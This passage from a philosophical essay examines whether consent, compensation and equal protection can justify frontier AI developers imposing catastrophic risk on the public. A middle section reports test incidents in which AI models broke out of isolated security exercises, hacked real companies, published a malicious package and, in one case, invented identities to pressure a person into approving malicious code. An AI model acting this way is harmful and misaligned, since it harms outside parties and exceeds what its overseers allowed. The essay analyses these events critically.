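# Consent and compensation as conditions for imposing AI risk

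## What it means to impose a risk, and who bears the risks of AI

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy concerned with when one person may expose another to danger. Two recurring conditions are that the people exposed consent and that they receive compensation, either for the exposure itself or for any resulting injury. The American philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette and the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed influential versions of these conditions with older technologies such as nuclear power in mind. Both conditions are hard to apply to artificial intelligence (AI), because a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make decisions that could harm people who have never dealt with them.

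*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), compares the release of an AI model to a taxi driver's proposal to jump a rising canal bridge. The driver asks a passenger, who is travelling with two close family members, whether to try it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger declines. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had to decide whether to release GPT-5. Altman was also weighing a benefit against a possible disaster, in this case an AI system that takes control of the world from humans and perhaps kills them all. But the taxi driver asks the people in the car, whereas Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives were at stake.

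Häggström notes two other differences. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable figure for the release of a new model, and the possible harm and the possible benefit are both larger in the AI case. He thinks all of this gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. That is plausible for the missing permission and the missing odds, but less clear for the larger stakes, because helping many millions of people is also a better reason to run a risk than saving five minutes.

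### Taking a risk and imposing one

Someone who climbs a cliff alone takes a risk, while the driver who jumps the bridge also imposes one on the passengers. A risk imposition is an act that exposes another person to a chance of harm, and a risk-bearer is a person who would suffer that harm if it occurred. In *Risk and Rights*, the philosopher Klaus Steigleder (2012) grants that it is often too simple to describe the imposer as active and the bearer as passive, since people contribute to their own exposure by where they stand or how they behave. The two sides still differ, because the bearers are often fully entitled to be where they are and the other party's act makes the place dangerous. Steigleder also speaks of risk wherever harm is a realistic possibility, even if nobody can attach a number to it. That broad usage is necessary for discussing AI because so little is known about the odds.

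Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), of the Australian science agency CSIRO, apply to AI a distinction from the literature on risk between deciding about a risk, benefiting from it and bearing it. One person may do several of these at once, and the solo climber does all three. Passengers benefit from the risk and bear it, but share in the decision only if the driver consults them. A sailor on the ship below the bridge would bear some risk without benefiting. Douglas and colleagues argue that people who bear a risk without a say in it depend on whoever decides, and that this dependence leaves them open to domination, republican political theorists' term for subjection to another's decisions.

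The taxi example also illustrates several kinds of consent. The passengers give actual consent if they agree to the jump, in words or by conduct. This is free informed consent if they are competent, nobody has pressured them, and they have been told about the 1% risk and understand it. A driver who announces the jump and infers agreement from the passengers staying in their seats relies on tacit consent. A driver who says nothing, and reasons that any sensible passenger in such a hurry would agree, relies on hypothetical consent, which is the agreement people would give under specified conditions, whether or not anyone has asked them. If the passengers vote two to one for the jump and the driver takes all three across, the jump is authorized by collective consent, which binds the members of a group who disagree.

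Ex ante compensation is given for exposure to a risk, before anyone knows whether harm will follow, such as a free ride that the driver offers before the jump. Ex post compensation is given for harm that has occurred, such as paying the passenger's hospital bills. A passenger who dies can receive nothing, so death is the standard example of an incompensable harm.

### Whether a chance of harm can wrong someone

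Suppose the driver jumps without asking and lands safely. It is not obvious that the passengers have anything to complain about. Douglas and colleagues distinguish harms from wrongs, since a reckless driver who hits nobody may do wrong without doing harm. It is hard to say what the wrong consists of and how small a risk can be and still be wrong to impose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* quotes Robert Nozick's 1974 question about how slight the probability of a rights-violating harm can be and still itself violate a right. It rejects the strictest answer, that any increase in the probability violates a right.

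Steigleder examines the views of two legal philosophers, Stephen Perry and John Oberdiek, who both hold that imposing a risk can infringe a right even though the risk is not itself a harm. Perry considers a toxin that makes a quarter of exposed workers ill. If only workers with certain bodily traits fall ill, each worker already has or lacks those traits, so the 25% describes the group and the limits of what anyone knows about it, rather than something that happens to each member. Perry instead bases the right on people's interest in not suffering harm, which gives them a second interest in not having the first endangered. Steigleder objects that Perry has yet to show that this second interest is strong enough to place duties on others. Oberdiek appeals to autonomy, arguing that risks narrow a person's acceptable options as hidden traps in the ground do, even if the person never learns of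 them. Steigleder answers that a worker immune to the toxin loses no options, and that well-marked holes in a pavement also limit where people can walk but give them no grounds for complaint, because people object to the danger rather than the loss of options.

Steigleder's own account starts from what the person acting can know. Smith picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, aims at Jones and pulls the trigger. The magazine turns out to be empty, so Jones was never in danger, yet Smith should not have done it, even if Jones never noticed. On this account, whether the act is wrong depends on what a reasonable person would have had to assume beforehand. The same reasoning applies to the taxi that lands safely, and to the release of GPT-5, which went ahead without a catastrophe. Häggström draws a historical parallel with the Manhattan Project, where physicists looked into whether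 a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work on the question was highly desirable. The first test went ahead anyway in July 1945. The people in charge did not know then, as physicists do now, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

A right against risk cannot be unconditional, because nearly everything people do in a modern society puts somebody else in a little danger. Steigleder therefore states two principles. Every person has a right that others not expose them to relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and also a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others. The first is a prima facie right, which holds unless a strong enough reason overrides it. Hansson's rule for acceptable risk also begins from a prima facie right. Steigleder's is the most useful of these arguments for AI, since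 it works without a known probability or a settled view on whether risk is a kind of harm. It leaves open what counts as a sufficient reason, and consent and compensation are candidates.

### Three AI cases

The risks of AI fall on people in very different positions, and three cases cover most of the range.

In the user case, a person opens an account with an AI chatbot, accepts the company's terms of service, and is later harmed through the product, for instance by acting on false medical information. The user chose to sign up and gets much of the benefit, but had no part in deciding how the company trained or tested the model. The company can claim actual consent because the user accepted the terms, but the user may not have known enough for that consent to be informed.

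The intrusion case comes from security tests in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more intrusions, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each of the three began as an exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

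One model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a scanner at a security company, and the model used stolen credentials from there to get further in. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not detected anything. In its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic added a fourth intrusion, from January, and reported that it had notified all affected parties. It judged the models' behaviour reckless, though confined to the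 exercises they had been set.

Other developers had similar accidents. Gold reported for CNN in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta's Muse Spark model had exploited a vulnerability in another company after an outside tester's mistake. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes a news report in which Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. In a British incident, the government's AI Security Institute had instead deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. One agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code, according to Ortutay's (2026) Associated Press article, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*.

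The outside organisations in these incidents were like the sailor under the bridge. They had no say in the tests, and their only benefit was whatever everyone gains from safer models. They were also few compared with the people who had borne the risk. While the connection was open, anyone who ran a system reachable over the internet could have become a target, and nobody could have known in advance whom to ask for consent or whom to compensate. Anthropic could identify the few victims and write to them only after the incidents.

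The risk of an AI catastrophe falls on everyone alive, including people who have never used a computer. Those who decide whether to impose this risk also bear it, just as a taxi driver shares the risk of a crash with the passengers. But almost everyone exposed to it has no part in the decision, and unlike a taxi passenger, nobody can opt out.

### How experts rate the chance of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert estimates of how likely AI risks are to lead to catastrophe. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, in three rounds from September to November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see the others' answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Experts rated only the risks they had relevant knowledge of,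 so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or harm on a comparable scale to things such as democracy and privacy.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments carried on as before. Saeri and colleagues also asked about a scenario of "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities in AI systems (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the centralisation of power (11%).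 The panel rated users and affected members of the public as highly to extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and placed the main responsibility with the developers of general-purpose models and with governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Saeri and colleagues give most of the reasons not to take these percentages at face value. The numbers are averages of personal beliefs. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than their colleagues do, and research on forecasting has found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy. Forecasting tournaments estimated only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, although some of the gap comes from a stricter definition, and one tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The description of pragmatic mitigations was so brief that each expert could have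 imagined different policies. Adding the 24 figures together would also be a mistake, since the catastrophes are probably correlated.

A $100 billion loss in which nobody dies counts as catastrophic on the study's scale, so none of its numbers is an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. The study does support the weaker claim that many people who work on these risks think very large harm within five years is a real possibility, and expect it to fall mainly on people other than those who could prevent it. Häggström puts the present risk of human extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages, and acknowledges that others can contest that judgement.

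### Eight thousand expected deaths

Even a far smaller probability gives a large number when the whole of humanity bears the risk. Many risk analysts measure a danger by its expected deaths, the probability of the accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Häggström does the sum for a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

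Häggström calls that an awful lot of corpses to build a single product on, but does not conclude from the number alone that the release is forbidden. The calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and decision theorists have never agreed on how far to trust such calculations. Häggström would not object at all to a probability of 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. The limit lies somewhere above that, and people disagree widely about where. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has set his own limit at a 2% risk of human extinction, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. That risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström also warns about applying such a limit to each new model separately. At 2% per release, the chance that humanity survives falls below one half at the 35th release, because 0.98<sup>35</sup> is about 0.49.

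The total also doesn't show how likely different death tolls are. Suppose a pollutant gives each of eight billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. It too causes 8,000 expected deaths, and the actual toll would almost certainly lie between 7,700 and 8,300. In Häggström's model, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. The two risks are equal in expected deaths, but someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths will consider Häggström's case worse, while someone who minds most about the near certainty that thousands will die will consider the pollutant worse.

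A further difficulty is how the risk is divided among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death with exposing a hundred people to a probability of 0.01 each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the method requires the first option, though many people would think it unfair to put so much risk on one person. The taxi and the AI release show the same conflict. Jumping the bridge causes 0.04 expected deaths, compared with Häggström's 8,000 for the release. Yet each person in the taxi runs a 1 in 100 risk of death, 10,000 times the risk that the release would impose on any individual. The release is therefore much worse when judged by total expected deaths, but much milder when judged by the risk to each person.

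Neither measure accounts for whether the people at risk agreed to the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a complete ethics of risk must distinguish between risks people take voluntarily, risks others impose on them that they accept, and risks others impose on them that they do not accept. If the three passengers had begged the driver to jump, the expected deaths would still be 0.04, but most people would judge the driver quite differently.

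## What free and informed consent requires

The passengers' agreement would count strongly in the taxi driver's favour, and on a stricter view the driver may not jump without it. Shrader-Frechette (1990), in *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks*, argues that imposing a technological hazard is justified only if the people affected have given free, informed consent. She later described giving this consent as a right that only those people hold. An engineer or a regulator may understand the hazard far better than they do, but has no authority to accept it for them.

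The same essay contains a milder standard, that society "ought to aim at obtaining free, informed consent to all risks". Under the strict rule, one person's refusal can make the whole imposition wrong, which looks unworkable once a risk reaches millions of people. A government can make progress towards the milder aim without fully achieving it. Many of Shrader-Frechette's practical proposals, such as citizens' panels and public money for local groups, fit this aim better than the strict rule.

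### Why experts do not get to decide

Shrader-Frechette's main opponents are risk assessors who believe that experts know the actual risk of a technology while the public has only a perception of it. If they were right, asking the public would be little more than a courtesy. She replies that expert figures also depend on assumptions, and that estimates of the same hazard typically differ by a factor of 100 to a million. In 1987, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that people exposed to formaldehyde from treated pressed wood could face a cancer risk of 2 in 10,000 over ten years. Experts at Harvard's School of Public Health called the assessment premature, while scientists at the American Cancer Society thought it understated the danger.

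She adds that risk assessors and other people often mean different things by risk. Assessors usually mean the probability of death. Most other people also care whether somebody imposed the hazard on them without asking, whether anyone understands it, and whether it threatens their civil liberties, so they can accept the assessors' probability and still object.

Shrader-Frechette goes further and denies that anyone can separate actual from perceived risk. That seems too strong, since a toxin kills at the same rate whatever people believe about it, and she grants that the dangers are real. She does not need this claim to argue for consent, because even an expert who knew the exact probability of an accident could not work out from it how much danger another person ought to put up with, or for what benefit.

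Her model is medicine, where a doctor may expose a patient to a risk that might bring no therapeutic benefit only if the patient or the patient's representative has agreed. The patient keeps the right to decide even when mistaken about the risk. This is compatible with requiring informed consent if one treats refusal and acceptance differently. When a patient refuses because of a mistake, the doctor can explain again but cannot go ahead, whereas agreement based on a mistake is not valid permission. By the same reasoning, public ignorance about AI undermines a developer's claim that the public has accepted its risks, but does not entitle the developer to ignore the public's objections.

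### The four elements

Research on human volunteers has the most detailed rules on consent. The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from 1979, starts from respect for persons, which means treating people as autonomous and protecting those whose autonomy is diminished. The National Academies' *Controlled Human Inhalation-Exposure Studies at EPA* (2017) describes how this works in a study. Investigators disclose the facts to someone who is capable of deciding and under no duress, and discuss the study until the volunteer understands it. The volunteer then decides based on his or her own values.

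Shrader-Frechette follows the usual practice in biomedical ethics and divides the same requirements into four elements. Consent fails if any of them is missing. Disclosure requires whoever wants to impose the risk to describe it fully and clearly. Understanding is a separate requirement because people can read and sign a consent form and still be unable to name the risks it described. Voluntariness means that nobody has coerced the person, and Shrader-Frechette counts some circumstances as coercive too. For example, prisoners offered early release for joining a dangerous experiment probably cannot consent freely, even if nobody threatens them. Competence is the ability to make the decision, which a small child lacks.

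### The consent dilemma and the Appalachian miners

These requirements have an awkward consequence, which Shrader-Frechette calls the consent dilemma. Her main illustration is dangerous work, and the argument has four steps:

1. It is legitimate to impose certain risks only after the people who will bear them have consented.
2. Valid consent to a dangerous job comes from someone who has a reasonable grasp of the danger, including its long-term effects, and whom money troubles do not force to take the job.
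3. As people's education and income rise, they become less willing to take dangerous jobs, so poorly educated or hard-up workers do most of them.
4. The people best able to give valid consent will therefore rarely give it, while many who appear to have given it were in no position to.

Shrader-Frechette's example is coal mining in Appalachia, in the eastern United States. When she wrote, absentee corporations controlled 80% of the region's land and mineral rights, and they also controlled the jobs. There was little other industry and no training for other work. A miner who was unwilling to leave home had to take a dangerous job or have none. Shrader-Frechette thinks his choice would probably not have been wholly voluntary even if the company had paid him generously and told him everything about the danger. She expects the same of towns that accept a toxic waste dump, since they are likely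 to need the money and know little about the hazard.

The third step is a claim about averages and may not hold for any particular worker. A man who has spent twenty years underground may understand roof falls much better than a lawyer who would never take the job. A lack of good alternatives also doesn't always invalidate consent. A patient with a fatal illness who agrees to risky surgery has no good alternative, yet surgeons rightly treat that consent as valid. But the surgeon did not cause the illness, whereas the mining companies profited from the shortage of other work and helped maintain it through their control of the land. The main reason to doubt the miners' consent is therefore that the companies asking for it also controlled what would happen if they refused.

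Shrader-Frechette concludes that society must either give up the traditional doctrine of consent or pay extra to people who would otherwise be unlikely to agree. By her own account, extra pay would not have helped the miners much. More money makes a dangerous job fairer, but it also makes the job harder for a desperate person to refuse. A wage high enough to attract people who have other job options would do more for consent, because their acceptance would be better evidence that the terms were reasonable. Whether dangerous jobs pay extra at all is disputed.

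### Negotiation as a route to consent

She proposes changing how companies and officials seek consent. She criticises a habit known as "decide, announce, defend", in which a company or agency chooses a site for a hazardous plant, tells the residents and then argues with them. Häggström's description of the release of GPT-5 fits this pattern. She would have the parties negotiate instead, under three conditions. The two sides should have roughly equal political and economic power, so taxpayers would fund experts, lawyers and staff for the citizens. The government would also pay for rival risk assessments that start from different assumptions and values. And a group of citizens and experts with no stake in the outcome would run the process, because an industry can gain influence over the agency that regulates it.

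Negotiation can work even when the science is unsettled. Shrader-Frechette describes a dispute that began in 1964 over a power project on the Hudson River and its effect on striped bass. More than a decade of research costing tens of millions of dollars did not produce a firm answer about the long-term harm. The EPA and five utility companies then negotiated a settlement that limited the damage without agreeing on its exact size. This is encouraging for AI, where the odds may also stay unknown for years. But the settlement was between a federal agency and companies, so it shows that organisations can agree under uncertainty, but not whether the people who lived along the river consented.

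Other cases described by Elizabeth Peelle, a sociologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, come closer to consent by residents. When the US Department of Energy wanted to build a store for nuclear waste in Tennessee, she reports, the project's "net local balance" changed from negative to positive after a citizens' task force was formed. In Wyoming, the utility behind a coal-burning plant agreed to pay for roads, policing, recreation and mental health services. That plan and two similar ones for nuclear plants cost each utility between $125,000 and $900,000 a year. Peelle chose successful negotiations and looked for what they had in common, which helps identify promising methods but gives little evidence of how often they work. All of the cases also involved a known site with identifiable neighbours.

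Some citizens object that negotiation lets developers bribe a poor community into giving up its safety. Shrader-Frechette answers that people who are free to choose will sometimes choose badly, in negotiations as in elections, and that the only way to prevent this is never to let them choose. Residents also tend to care as much about independent monitoring, information and a share in decisions as about money. She would keep national environmental standards as a minimum that no community could bargain away. If people are so poor that they would trade their health for a job, she blames society for their poverty rather than blaming the negotiation.

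The minimum standards are the best part of this reply, because they limit what a desperate community can lose. The last point is harder to accept after the argument that poverty undermined the miners' consent. If it did, poverty also undermines a poor town's consent, whoever is to blame for it. Public money for experts would make the town better informed but would not give it another source of jobs. A town's vote also binds residents who voted against the plant. Shrader-Frechette mentions people in Oregon who voted for a copper smelter because they needed the work, although it endangered everyone nearby. She appeals to the liberal principle that people may take any risk that affects only themselves, but that principle does not cover the smelter.

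Another objection is that a strict consent rule would forbid compulsory vaccination. Shrader-Frechette replies that people who refuse a vaccine endanger others, and that the right to refuse ends where other people's right to bodily security begins. This reply gives less support to an AI developer who claims that people who object to a new model are delaying a cure for cancer, because an unvaccinated person can infect someone, whereas the objectors are only delaying a benefit. The developer's argument is stronger if AI would protect humanity from some other disaster, which is Aaronson's reason for tolerating some risk of extinction. Like a vaccine maker, the developer would still have to provide evidence that the protection is real and outweighs the danger.

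### What developers can disclose

Disclosure is easiest when the people at risk are users. A company that knows its chatbot sometimes gives false medical information can say so prominently, and a sentence deep in the terms of service is hardly full and clear disclosure. Disclosure was harder with the intrusions. Before the tests, Anthropic could not have told the companies its models later attacked that the internet connection was open, because it did not know. It could have published a general warning that it was training models to break into simulated targets and that the isolation might fail, but few of the companies at risk would have had reason to read it. After the intrusions, victims who had noticed nothing depended on Anthropic to tell them.

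Shrader-Frechette addressed the problem of undisclosed and unknown risks in the 2000s, when she wrote about nanomaterials, substances engineered at a scale of millionths of a millimetre. Even specialists did not know how toxic many of these were. She argued that people could still give or withhold genuine consent if whoever informed them also disclosed the relevant unknowns. For an AI catastrophe, an honest statement would have to include the wide disagreement between Saeri and colleagues' panel and the forecasting tournaments, and say that nobody knows how to resolve it.

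A person can consent to a risk of unknown size. The first volunteers to take a new drug do so, but the researchers limit what they are agreeing to by giving the drug to a few people at a time, watching them closely and letting them leave whenever they like. If the public were told only that a new AI model might be harmless or might kill everyone, and there were no limit on who was exposed and no way to withdraw, people would know more than they did before, but they would be agreeing to almost any outcome.

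Informed consent also depends on who looks for the risks, because nobody can disclose a danger that nobody has investigated. Shrader-Frechette complained that the US government spent only about 1% of its nanotechnology budget, some $10 million of $1 billion a year, on health and environmental dangers, and that companies with products to sell did much of the safety research. An AI developer has the best access to its own models, but it also has a commercial reason to stop looking early. Anthropic's review of its test runs shows that a company can search its own records and publish embarrassing results, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to check a company that is unwilling to do the same.

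### What the public expects of AI

Informed consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to, but the public and AI developers expect quite different things from AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's responding staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of these staff thought that AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey questioned 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today.

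The disagreement is therefore mainly about the future. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. So the public and the staff seem to reason similarly about how powerful AI would affect jobs, but disagree about how powerful AI will be.

Consent covers only what a person had in mind when they agreed. A tenant who lets the landlord repair the kitchen has not agreed to let the landlord demolish the house. Similarly, someone who is content with AI because they expect a better search engine has not agreed to a system that could do most of the work of a research laboratory. If developers expect to build such a system and know that the public is picturing a better search engine, they cannot treat the public's calm as informed acceptance.

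The gap does not show which group is right. Anthropic's staff work with the technology every day and may know about models that the company has not released. But they also chose to work there, talk mostly to one another about these questions, and may profit if the company succeeds. A developer could still seek consent before the question is settled by telling people what it expects to build and how confident it is, and letting them decide whether to believe it.

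The survey also doesn't measure whether people know about the dangers of AI. Someone could expect a benefit such as a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 without ever having thought about how an AI system might escape human control. People can also have modest expectations of AI's abilities and still worry about its effects. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the US public expects generative AI to assist with 10% of US work hours by 2030, while AI experts expect 80%. Yet only 23% of the public are positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 73% of the experts. A developer would therefore be wrong to treat the public's low expectations as approval.

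Ordinary people can still understand the risk. Surgical patients need to know what could happen to them, roughly how likely it is, and what else they could do, but they don't need to know much physiology. For advanced AI, people would need to know that the systems sometimes act in ways their makers did not intend, that specialists disagree widely about the chance of a disaster, and that the worst outcomes would be irreversible. Most adults could follow that in a few minutes, so lack of understanding is probably the easiest of the failures to fix.

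### People who cannot decide and people who cannot leave

When the people at risk are a product's users, competence to consent is a problem mainly for children. A company can reduce the problem by asking a parent, who can also keep the child away from the product. When the risk is to everyone alive, the people who cannot consent for themselves include all young children and many adults with severe dementia. Under the medical model, a representative would decide for each of them. But a representative is supposed to judge what is good for one particular person, and a parent who rejected the risk on a child's behalf could not remove the child from it.

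The same lack of exit makes adults' consent involuntary. A user who dislikes the terms can close the account unless an employer or school requires the product, in which case the user's position is more like the miner's. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports from a May 2026 survey that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, and that 63% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine or would do so within five years. Only 16% expected that it would never significantly affect them. These answers suggest that most Americans don't think they can realistically avoid AI, but they are weak evidence about freedom of choice, since people can expect to be affected by something they gladly chose.

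The organisations in the intrusion cases could have reduced their exposure only by taking their systems off the internet, and they had no particular reason to think they should. Staying online was therefore not tacit consent to attacks by a developer's test models.

The miner could at least refuse the risk by leaving the valley, though leaving meant great hardship. Moving away would not protect people from a global AI catastrophe, and most of those exposed to the risk have never been asked whether they accept it. Shrader-Frechette's negotiations were meant for people who could not easily get away from a hazard, and they relied on residents whom an organiser could find and invite to a meeting. For a risk to the whole world, the nearest substitutes for those residents are governments and other bodies that claim to speak for the people exposed.

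## Equal protection from risk

A government that accepts a risk on its people's behalf can still leave some of them in far more danger than others. Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, therefore adds a second requirement, equal protection. Everyone must have the same standard of protection, so a low average risk does not excuse a high risk for a few. This requirement is separate from consent because a majority can freely agree to terms that are bad for a minority.

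### Who has to justify unequal treatment

She bases the requirement on a principle of prima facie political equality. Under this principle, treating people and communities the same is presumed right, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who would deny "equal protection to some minority that is exposed to societal risk". Her reasons for starting from equality include that all humans have the same capacity for a happy life and that free, informed and rational people would probably agree to equal rights. Her most persuasive reason concerns the right to life. If a majority could put a minority in extra danger without compensation or a good reason, the minority's right to bodily security would hold only when the majority found it convenient.

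She made the principle central to her 2002 book *Environmental Justice*. In a review, the philosopher Katie McShane complains that the book never states the principle clearly, but she identifies two components. The distributive component concerns how society shares out benefits and burdens. The participative component gives everyone an equal opportunity for consideration when decisions are made, with the same rights to consent, due process and compensation that medical patients have. Equal treatment here means treating people in proportion to the strength of their claims, which can depend on merit, special needs or compensation already owed.

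Equal protection therefore differs from identical treatment. In *Human Rights and Duties to Alleviate Environmental Injustice* (2007), Shrader-Frechette reports that children are generally at least ten times more sensitive to pollutants than adults, and that for some pesticides the lethal dose in young animals is 1% of the adult dose. A pollution limit set for adults treats children the same as adults but protects them much less. She compares this with schooling, where equal rights entitle gifted or disabled children to an education suited to them rather than one designed for the average pupil.

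According to the 2007 article, defenders of an institution under which some people's rights are far less secure than others' can meet the burden of proof by showing that the inequality has a purely natural cause, that the victims receive adequate compensation, or that no workable alternative exists. Efficiency alone is not a sufficient defense. In an earlier chapter, *Risk-Cost-Benefit Methodology and Equal Protection* (1986), Shrader-Frechette accepts unequal treatment that works to everyone's advantage, but any compensation this requires must actually reach the people who lose. Economists often use a weaker test, under which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Hansson's rule also includes a condition of fairness.

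A chatbot with a low overall rate of harmful medical advice may still have a high rate among children, or among sick people with no doctor to check its answers. A company that knows only the overall rate cannot show that it protects all its users equally. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would spread the harm about as evenly as possible, so the distributive component gives little ground for complaint except that some people gain far more from AI than others. The participative component gives much more ground for complaint, because a few executives make the decisions and almost nobody else has a say.

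### The de minimis dilemma

Regulators cannot remove every risk, so they need a threshold below which they ignore a risk as de minimis, or too small to matter. When Shrader-Frechette wrote, they often set it at a one-in-a-million increase in a person's average annual probability of death, which is roughly the death rate from natural hazards. Her de minimis dilemma is that without a threshold, nobody would know how much to spend on pollution control, but a threshold based on an average cannot give everyone equal protection.

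Suppose a factory's emissions reach a million people. The risk is zero for 990,000 of them, and the other 10,000 each run a 1 in 10,000 risk of death every year. The average is one in a million, so the factory passes, although those 10,000 people run a hundred times the permitted risk. Real differences can be larger. She cites an assessment of a waste incinerator in which the maximum individual cancer risk varied by a factor of 1,000, and adds that people's sensitivity to toxins can differ by a factor of more than 200. Together, these differences could make one person's risk over 100,000 times that of another person included in the same average.

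People at above-average risk tend to belong to certain groups, including children, old people, people with allergies, people harmed by earlier exposures, and the poor. A city can meet its air standard while its Black residents, who more often live in the polluted districts, breathe worse air than its white residents. A limit on the risk to each individual would avoid this problem, though a regulator would still have to find the most vulnerable people and measure their exposure.

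Her account of a dispute over steel mills shows how an average can be used to argue against regulation. In 1987 the EPA proposed tighter limits on emissions from coke ovens. Assessors working for the industry replied that even on the EPA's upper estimate, the emissions would cause only one extra cancer per 1,000 residents over their lifetimes, and asked whether that was worth a regulation. She describes this as a thousand times the level that the government usually prohibits. That seems unfair to the industry, because the one in 1,000 is a lifetime risk and she elsewhere gives the usual level as an annual one. Spread over 70 years, one in 1,000 is about 14 in a million a year, which is still well above the usual level. The people who bore this risk lived beside the mills and had not agreed to it.

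Some philosophers reject de minimis thresholds. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that such a threshold either tells people to ignore risks they should not ignore, even somebody's certain death, or cannot be used by people with ordinary limits on their knowledge. Anyone's death can be divided into millions of possible times and causes, each with a probability below one in a million, so a person who applied a one-in-a-million threshold to each would ignore them all. Adding the risks together avoids this mistake but requires the decision-maker to know about every risk that belongs in the total. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, maintain that problems arise whichever way one applies the principle. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to defend the principle with a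 conception of risk that does not rest on probability. Regulators will still need a cut-off whoever is right, but the objection is a good reason to distrust one that they apply to each risk separately.

### The contributors dilemma

The same problem appears in what Shrader-Frechette calls the contributors dilemma. Regulators accept many small exposures to asbestos, vinyl chloride, radiation and other carcinogens because each is too small to cause statistically detectable harm, but together the exposures kill many people. Regulators who reject them must control an enormous number of substances at great expense, while those who accept them allow companies to jointly cause harm that no single company would be allowed to cause.

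She writes that 90% of cancers are environmentally induced, but this counts smoking as an environmental cause. Her 2007 article gives the US National Cancer Institute's estimate that industrial pollution alone causes about 10% of US cancer deaths, or some 60,000 a year, which is enough to support the argument.

She illustrates the dilemma with a story by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred unarmed tribesmen are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one tribesman's meal. Before the next raid, the bandits have moral doubts. They notice that each bowl contains 100 baked beans, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No tribesman can tell the difference that any one bandit makes, and the bandits leave pleased, believing they have done no harm. But the tribesmen have lost all their food, as they did the week before.

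Glover answers with what he calls the principle of divisibility. He would count each contribution as a fraction of the total harm, even when it is too small for anyone to notice, as Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) explain. The bandits took 10,000 beans between them, so each is responsible for 100 beans, or one lunch. By the same reasoning, a company whose emissions are harmless on their own is responsible for its share of the deaths that all the emissions cause.

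Philosophers still disagree about cases, described by Nefsky (2023), in which enough people acting differently would prevent a serious harm, yet no one person's choice seems to make a difference. A dangerous AI release is more straightforward because a 2% chance of catastrophe is a serious risk even if no other company releases anything. The dilemma arises because a developer or regulator that tolerates 2% for one model may tolerate it again for the next, and for the one after that.

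### Thirty-five releases

If each release carries a probability *p* of catastrophe and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

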